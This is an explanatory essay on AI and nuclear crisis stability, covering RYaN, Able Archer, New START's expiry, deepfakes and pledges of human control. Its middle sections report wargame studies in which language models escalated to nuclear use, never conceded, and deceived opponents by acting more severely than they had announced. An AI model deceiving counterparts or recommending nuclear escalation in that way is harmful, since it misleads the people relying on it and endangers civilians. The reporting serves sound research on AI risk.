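The KGB also had a computer model of relative power. According to the American review, it held about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength, which Soviet analysts had chosen by asking what had decided the Second World War. The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. The KGB thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40, and in 1984 the score was 45.

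A score of this kind might show that an attack would be tempting, but not that anyone was planning one. It relates to C₁ and C₂, the costs of striking first and striking second, but Soviet leaders wanted to know q.

The collection of signs had a different fault. Gordievsky said his colleagues in London did not expect an attack, but reported suspicious signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow grew more worried and asked for more. Suppose an office watches 100 signs, and each looks abnormal one week in 20 for innocent reasons. If the officers report the five or so abnormal signs each week and leave out the 95 or so normal ones, headquarters receives about 260 warnings a year even if nobody is preparing an attack.

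In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to rehearse the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response.

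Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". A 1984 American intelligence estimate had judged that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet officers knew they were watching an exercise, and that RYaN was barely working by then. The Warsaw Pact also had a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who has said he reported that no attack was coming. The sceptics' account seems more likely for the Soviet leadership as a whole, but it does not vindicate RYaN, because if Soviet leaders stayed calm, they did so on better evidence than RYaN indicators such as lit windows.

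### What AI could add

RYaN passed on only bad news, a flaw that software could now correct. Language models can read speeches, budgets, local newspapers and intelligence reports in many languages, and record normal signs as carefully as abnormal ones. An analyst can also ask a model to argue for the explanation that nobody in the office favours. The table uses invented judgements to show the kind of comparison a model could draft in minutes for an episode like Able Archer.

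| Sign | If NATO is only exercising | If NATO is about to attack | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More coded messages | Very likely | Very likely | Almost none |
| Ministries lit up at night | Likely | Likely | Almost none |
| A similar exercise took place the year before | Very likely | Possible, as cover | Points weakly to an exercise |
| Soldiers' families stay in West Germany | Nearly certain | Less likely | Points to an exercise |
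| Hospitals near the front empty their wards | Very unlikely | Likely | Points to an attack |

Many of RYaN's signs belong in the top two rows. An analyst who disagrees with an entry has to say which one and why, and this exposes assumptions that a single summary would hide.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants to go further and use AI to predict how China would react to American attacks. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, rejects giving a computer any authority to launch, but says American planners in a war with China would need to know how far they could go without provoking a nuclear reply. The proposed model would combine profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed aims, the position of all forces and how much each side has at stake. For a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan island, it might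 estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would use this as one input among several. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts such reactions better than people do.

It is hard to check whether a model accurately estimates the chance that China would use nuclear weapons. Planners would need about 80 similar crises with known outcomes to distinguish a 10 per cent chance from a 20 per cent chance with reasonable confidence, and China has never used a nuclear weapon. They could test the model on lesser events, such as Chinese reactions to sanctions or naval incidents. Good results would be encouraging, but a leader facing defeat in a major war may not behave as he did over sanctions. Human experts' forecasts are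 also hard to check, but experts are less likely to state them as precise figures such as 68 per cent.

A more modest use is to look for paths of escalation that planners have missed. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the researcher Leo Keay describes giving a language model a collection of doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then running scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these runs, the first state to use nuclear weapons tended to do so when it was about to lose a regional war, well before its own survival was in doubt, and the use usually stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players and takes the agreement as support, but it is weak support because the material given to the model already included lessons from wargames. The method is more useful for finding a dangerous path than for estimating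 how often states would take it, because planners can examine a path on its merits once they have seen it.

### Where the judgement could go wrong

Data on nuclear decisions are scarce, and the public data are misleading. Zatsepina points out that many close calls may still be secret, so a program would learn from an incomplete record without any sign of what was missing. Panda and Reddie (2026) observe in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that states overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires others to believe they are willing. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model that learns from public statements may overestimate q for every nuclear state.

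Mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks like oneself, is a second source of error. Zatsepina's main example is Russia. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" covers a continuous effort to influence an adversary, in peace and in war, by military and other means. Western writers more often mean a threat held in reserve. A program designed around the Western meaning may classify a Russian show of force as preparation for an attack when Russia means it as a warning. Zatsepina offers no evidence that this has happened, and a language model trained on a wide range of text may describe the Russian concept more accurately than many officials could. But the model would still have to apply that concept when an official's question assumes the Western one.

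An enemy can also plant evidence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that China's military has recently practised deceiving an opponent's AI in wargames, and that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images. A state that knows which signs its rival tracks can fake them, or hide real preparations by keeping those signs normal. Reading more sources offers little protection if many of them were written by the same office.

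Zatsepina concludes that more AI will not bring more stability under current conditions, because the helpful uses depend on transparent programs, agreed procedures and mutual trust. This argument is persuasive for systems that two rivals would have to share. It is weaker when a government uses AI privately to check its own analysis, because that depends mainly on officials listening when the check contradicts them, not on trust from the enemy.

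### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Researchers have studied how language models judge an opponent by having the models play national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented nations. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that small changes to the scenario changed the models' choices. Developers have long since replaced the models used in these studies.

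Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a longer game in 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. It worked as follows:

- Two invented powers resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads. Beta has 347, but a much larger army.
- On each turn, a model assesses itself and its opponent, forecasts the opponent's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides move at once.
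- There are 30 possible actions, from surrender through sanctions and conventional war to the destruction of cities. The models see descriptions, while Payne's program gives each action a hidden score of up to 1,000.
- The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game.
- At nuclear levels, each action has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that makes it one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knows.

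Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games. Nine could run for 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
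| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions close to what it had announced | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Forecasts close to the opponent's action | 66% | 51% | 59% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, which is the 95 per cent reported in headlines. That figure covers more than nuclear strikes, because Payne counts every action from a tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher ones are only threats against cities. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) correctly uses the same percentage for threats, which both sides made in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into the other two.

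No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their own level of force after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat.

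The models also deceived each other without being told to. Payne told Axios he was surprised by how easily they grasped deception (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but once its actions reached the nuclear range, most were more severe than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, apparently without considering that Claude might be doing it on purpose. Human analysts make the same kind of error, known as mirror-imaging.

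Knowing an opponent's record helped the models forecast its moves fairly well in most turns, but misled them when the opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still forecast another false threat. GPT-5.2 struck on that turn, which decided the game.

In one war-game scenario, both sides received a briefing that the enemy was about to launch and that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In one game, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude pointed out that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on a mistake could itself cause the war. It began by pulling its forces back and eventually won. Two models can therefore reach opposite judgements from the same alarming briefing, as two advisers might.

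### What the games show about real crises

Panda and Reddie argue that treating games between language models as wargames is a category error, because wargames exist to study how people decide under pressure and these games yield data about language models. The escalation does not surprise them, since the models were trained on far more text about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Keay also thinks the King's games offer limited insight into real escalation.

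Other objections concern the rules. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents in Payne's games could only make an action more severe, and that 46 of them occurred in 21 games. It adds that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or something more severe in at most 11 per cent of its actions, a much less alarming figure than 95 per cent of games. A long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons at least once. If it does so in 5 per cent of turns, independently each time, it will do so at least once in 64 per cent of 20-turn games.

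The scoring matters at least as much. The game gave territory to the more forceful side, and threats against cities earned little until somebody had used a tactical weapon, so a model could make its threats count for more by using one. The loser of a nuclear exchange lost points and forces but no people, so the game gave little weight to what deters real leaders and cannot show whether survivable forces would restrain a government.

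Payne answers some of these objections. He writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but that officials already use them for analysis and need to know how they reason. He rejects the charge that the Cold War setting primed the models to escalate, because each model played both sides and three models with identical briefings behaved very differently. This is a good reply about the setting, but it does not address the objection to the scoring, which rewarded all three models for the same thing. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The deadline effect is probably the most useful result, since officials are likely to consult a model under a deadline. However, the deadline scenarios also differed from the others in what was at stake.

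### When a model only advises

Two studies from August 2026 tested the models as advisers. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and put each question to eight models five times. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The recommendations varied with the country asking for advice. For North Korea, 31 per cent of answers favoured a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

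In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise the only nuclear-armed side in a board game. Touchent told them that a launch would win at once, that no retaliation was possible and that the leadership expected to win, but did not mention civilians. When the side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the question in English and told the model which language to reason in. It recommended a launch 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

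GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 studies, which makes it possible to see how much the test itself matters.

| Study | Role of GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Adviser, with retaliation impossible | 93–100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser in varied crises | Under 2% of answers |

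These figures are hard to compare directly because some count games and others count answers, and Payne's include the two threats against cities. Even so, the range is too wide for any one figure to describe how the model would advise a government. Newer models may do better or worse on each test. A defence ministry would have to test the exact system it meant to use, with its own instructions and documents, under several deadlines and in more than one language.

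It would also have to ask each question more than once. In Jensen and colleagues' study, models gave the same answer to a question about escalation all five times in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of getting that advice, while one who asks up to five times has a 67 per cent chance. Moscow's desire for bad news shaped what RYaN's officers sent, and a hawkish official could similarly get the advice they wanted from a language model by repeating the question.

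None of these three studies included a person who heard the advice and then decided. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine that disagrees with them. That is probably true of a leader who has made up his mind. But if a leader is 80 per cent sure of an attack and would strike at 85, the advice only has to make him slightly more confident, and he might not notice that it has.

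People escalate in wargames even without AI. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. *Play to prevent* also proposes experimental wargames to study how AI advice might change a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games about AI and nuclear crises, played by people with at least ten years' experience in national security. To test AI advice directly, researchers could give several groups of such people the same ambiguous evidence, let only some groups consult a model, and compare how sure each group becomes that an attack is coming.

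## Letting the adversary see the truth: hotlines, inspections and pledges on AI

A government that uses AI to judge its rival's intentions is still guessing, but rivals can also correct each other's guesses. Each has a selfish reason to do so, because an enemy that wrongly expects an attack may strike first. But a state planning an attack would also send reassuring messages, so information is most useful when it is hard to fake.

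### Four false beliefs and how to correct them

A hotline lets one leader explain a movement that the other can see but might misread. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft to help, which Soviet officers could have mistaken for the start of American attacks on Egypt. Johnson used the hotline, then a teleprinter, to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin what the aircraft were doing, and Kosygin told Egypt. But a hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

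Advance notice of a missile test keeps a rival from mistaking it for an attack. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range launches. China isn't a party, but it gave the United States some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The notice also has to reach the rival's radar crews. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in 1995, but the message never got to the crews.

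Data exchanges correct exaggerated beliefs about the size of a force. The 2010 New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces and required the two countries to exchange data on them regularly. In the last full exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. An American planner inclined to assume many more could check that assumption against the declared figure.

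Inspections can check such figures and test other suspicions. In the late 1990s, American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors went there in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The visit could not rule out a secret plant elsewhere, and North Korea later turned out to be working on uranium enrichment.

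### What ended with New START

New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, expired on 5 February 2026. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* says the checks on those limits included up to 18 inspections a year by each side, about 2,000 notifications a year and a complete set of data every six months. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, but their number had to be evident.

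Satellites can count missiles but can't see how many warheads each one carries. Suppose a state has 400 silos, and its rival has 100 missiles that each carry four warheads but have room for ten. With inspections, the state knows that it faces about 400 warheads, one for each silo. Without them, it may assume that the same missiles carry 1,000, enough to aim two at every silo. If the warheads have a 200-metre aiming error, as in the earlier example, the state would expect 230 silos to survive in the first case but only 132 in the second.

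New START allowed ten of these warhead counts a year. If 30 of the 100 missiles carried extra warheads, ten random checks would find at least one of them about 97 per cent of the time. If only three did, the checks would find one about 26 per cent of the time. Inspections were therefore likely to expose cheating on a scale that could threaten the other side's forces, but could easily miss a small excess.

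Much of this had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. According to *After New START* (2026), US officials reported that Russia stayed below the limits to the end, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that it may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. The excess would hardly have mattered militarily, but without inspections it was hard to determine whether it had happened.

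Nothing comparable has replaced New START. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not reply before the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) records that on the day the treaty expired he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". No negotiations were under way then, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. The hotline and the 1988 agreement on launch notices don't depend on New START, so the two sides can still explain a sudden event. But they have lost the means of checking the slower changes that make each suspect the other of preparing a disarming strike.

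### Checking forces from space

AI could do part of the inspectors' work remotely. A program would compare each new satellite image of a base with earlier images and with the declared numbers, and flag a new silo or a missing bomber for an analyst to review. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, put the use of AI in verification on the agenda of its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

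The software's accuracy depends on what it is looking for. In 2017 a team at the University of Missouri tested a neural network by searching satellite images of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. People checking the network's suggestions took 42 minutes to do a search that took 60 hours by eye, with about the same 90 per cent accuracy. Vehicles are harder to identify than these sites, which have a distinctive layout and don't move. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that American soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, but neither result measures how well it would count nuclear launchers whose owner was trying to hide them.

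Declarations make the software much more useful. Suppose a program makes one false detection for every 1,000 square kilometres it searches. A search of a million square kilometres would give analysts 1,000 false leads to investigate. If the other side declares 40 bases of 25 square kilometres each, searching only those bases would produce about one. Analysts could still miss launchers hidden elsewhere, but a single confirmed launcher outside the declared bases would be evidence of cheating. Remote analysis therefore works better alongside a data exchange than as a substitute for one.

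The same images can help an attacker. The main difference is how recent they need to be. A treaty inspector can use a week-old image, but someone targeting a mobile launcher needs one that is minutes old. By the earlier formula, it would take more than 100,000 warheads to cover the area a launcher could reach in a day of continuous driving. The START treaty of 1991 took advantage of this by letting each side ask the other to park its mobile launchers in the open at a base, where satellites could count them. The launchers could then disperse.

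Delay doesn't remove the whole problem, because an attacker can keep the pictures and use them to train software that later recognises launchers on patrol. The decoys and concealment that protect launchers also make them hard to count accurately. New START banned concealment that hindered verification, but that ban has expired too. A country with many launchers and plenty of room may accept the risk of showing some of them. A small state with few roads has good reason to refuse, and its rivals may then assume the worst about how many it has.

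### Faked voices and doubted truths

Fabricated audio and video can create a false belief faster than an inspection can correct one. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that someone had used AI to imitate the voice and writing of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. Officials described the attempt as unsophisticated and unsuccessful. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a faked video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. A few days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister quoted a fake front page of a British newspaper in parliament to praise the country's air force.

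People can also dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Some people insisted that a genuine video of him was AI-generated because he seemed to have six fingers. He then filmed himself in a café and showed his hands.

None of these fakes is known to have changed a military decision, and governments have better sources than social media. The danger is greatest when a leader has to respond to a message before he can check it. He might receive a fake video of his rival ordering an attack, or a real call in which the rival explains that a launch was an accident. If he believes the video or disbelieves the call, he will overestimate q, the chance that the enemy will attack.

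The main defence is a channel that checks who sent a message, so that nobody has to judge whether a face or voice is real. With a digital signature, the sender's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the message. The receiver's device checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if the message has been changed. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 are a reason to use newer, post-quantum signatures. Hanging up and ringing back on a known number is a simpler precaution that would also have stopped the false Rubio.

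A crisis line also has to keep working when other networks fail. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has been developing one called CATALINK, which does not yet connect any governments. It would let leaders of several nuclear states exchange short encrypted texts on simple devices, over whatever radio or satellite links still worked, without the internet. None of these governments would trust a device that a rival built in secret, so the design would be open for all of them to check for hidden flaws. No such system could establish that a message is honest, since a leader can lie over an authenticated line.

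### Who has promised human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls this an encouraging precedent but notes that the two leaders did not define how human control should work in practice. The fully automated chain of warning and advice described earlier would satisfy the wording, as long as a president gave the order.

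France and Britain make a broader promise to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which includes the warning and advice that come before the order. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 used almost the same words. Congress then wrote a narrower principle into the defence authorization act for 2025, under which AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The provision states a policy rather than imposing a ban, and it sets no test for compliance.

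Meanwhile, AI is moving into the informing stage. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large streams of data. This use is compatible with the American promises if people check the results, but nobody outside the command can tell how well they check.

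The UN General Assembly first addressed the subject in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear states to publish policies for implementing this. It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents included the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. All nuclear states either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

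Three governments that had themselves promised human control thus voted against a resolution demanding it. They may have objected because the resolution covers the whole command system and calls for published doctrine. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation objected more broadly to a companion resolution on military AI, which it thought risked leading to "a global governance regime". In 2026, India told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that human judgement must remain central to nuclear decisions, according to Ballawar (2026) in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*.

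| Pledge | What it covers | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control; AI that warns or advises |
| France and Britain | Informing the decision and carrying it out | Which actions are "critical" |
| US defence act for 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | How to test it; AI advice beforehand |
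| Resolution 80/23, not binding | The whole nuclear command system | How much oversight is enough |
| India, 2026 | Human judgement in nuclear decisions | How it applies to particular systems |

A rival could not verify any of these pledges. Congress can question American officials in secret about the American pledges, and resolution 80/23 invites states to report voluntarily on their safeguards.

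Diplomacy continued in 2026 without closing these gaps. UN members held their first meeting on military AI in Geneva in June (Klare (2026), *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). In the General Assembly, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons that is not specifically about nuclear weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, but the nine nuclear states had boycotted the conference (WSB Radio (2026), *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*).

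### Seeing automation that isn't there

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't detect software that lets a machine order a launch. A state therefore has to judge from indirect signs whether its rival has automated retaliation, and most of these signs have innocent explanations. Faster communications and AI for analysing warnings would accompany an automated system, but they would also accompany one in which people make every decision. Public statements about speed are weak evidence too, because generals like to advertise it. Perimeter, the Soviet backup system, gives American planners a reason to suspect Russia, and a state may encourage such suspicions to make its threats more credible.

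A hypothetical example shows how such signs can mislead. An analyst initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the rival has automated its launch. The rival then buys AI for its command system, which the analyst considers twice as likely if launch is automated, so the estimate rises to 18 per cent. The rival's officials refuse to discuss the purchase, which the analyst considers one and a half times as likely under automation, and the estimate reaches 25 per cent. An unusually fast launch exercise, which the analyst again considers twice as likely under automation, raises it to 40 per cent, even though all three events could easily occur in a state where officers still carry out every launch.

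Suppose the rival now promises human control. The analyst thinks that nine in ten honest states would make this promise, but so would six in ten of those that had secretly automated. The estimated chance that the rival has automated therefore falls only from 40 to 31 per cent. The promise is weak evidence because deceivers can easily make it too. Showing visitors a control room would have a similar weakness, because they would see that people can take part in a launch but not whether the machine can bypass them.

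A leader who wrongly believes that a machine controls his rival's nuclear forces may fear an accidental launch and see less point in using the hotline to calm his rival. He may also automate his own forces because he expects no time to respond, and his rival would then be right to suspect him of automation.

### Measures a rival could see

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a longer list of confidence-building measures in 2021, in *AI and International Stability*, written for the Center for a New American Security. Their proposals included:

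- an agreement on incidents involving autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the American and Soviet navies used from 1972
- exchanges of information about how states test military AI
- markings or signals that show how autonomous a system is, and areas where autonomous systems may not go
- human control over nuclear launch, and a ban on uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

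The proposals about visible behaviour are the most promising. If an uncrewed boat comes too close to a submarine, both navies know it, and they can complain, compare records and improve the rules. A ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers would be easier to check than a ban on launch software, because each side could watch the other's test flights. Aircraft that can fly with or without a crew would still cause arguments. Russia's Poseidon torpedo is an obstacle, because Moscow would have to give up a weapon it has spent years developing. Information about software testing is harder to assess, because a government could describe good procedures that it doesn't follow. Describing its real procedures in detail might also help an enemy fool the software.

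The Rome declaration of July 2026, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), is more ambitious. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It also calls on states to lower alert levels, move away from launching on warning and protect nuclear command from cyberattack. More than 200 people took part in the assembly that produced it, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026).

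The proposed treaty has the same problem as the pledges. Its parties would have to define "reckless" in a way that separates a program that predicts when a radio will fail from one that ranks targets, and then find out which of them a rival was running. The European Leadership Network expects negotiations to take a long time and suggests starting with smaller steps, such as notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems and agreed procedures for reporting AI accidents. Like Shanahan, it wants AI-generated assessments disclosed, and it adds that decision-makers need the authority and time to reject them. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation.

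The declaration's call for fail-safe reviews is easier to act on. In such a review, a government examines its own nuclear forces for ways AI could corrupt data, trigger an unauthorised launch or stop a person from intervening. The review needs no treaty or inspectors, and it makes a mistaken launch less likely even if no rival does the same. But a secret review gives a rival no reason to be less afraid. To reassure the rival as well, the government would have to publish something specific, such as a list of functions it does not let AI perform, and accept that the rival will look for signs that the list is false.
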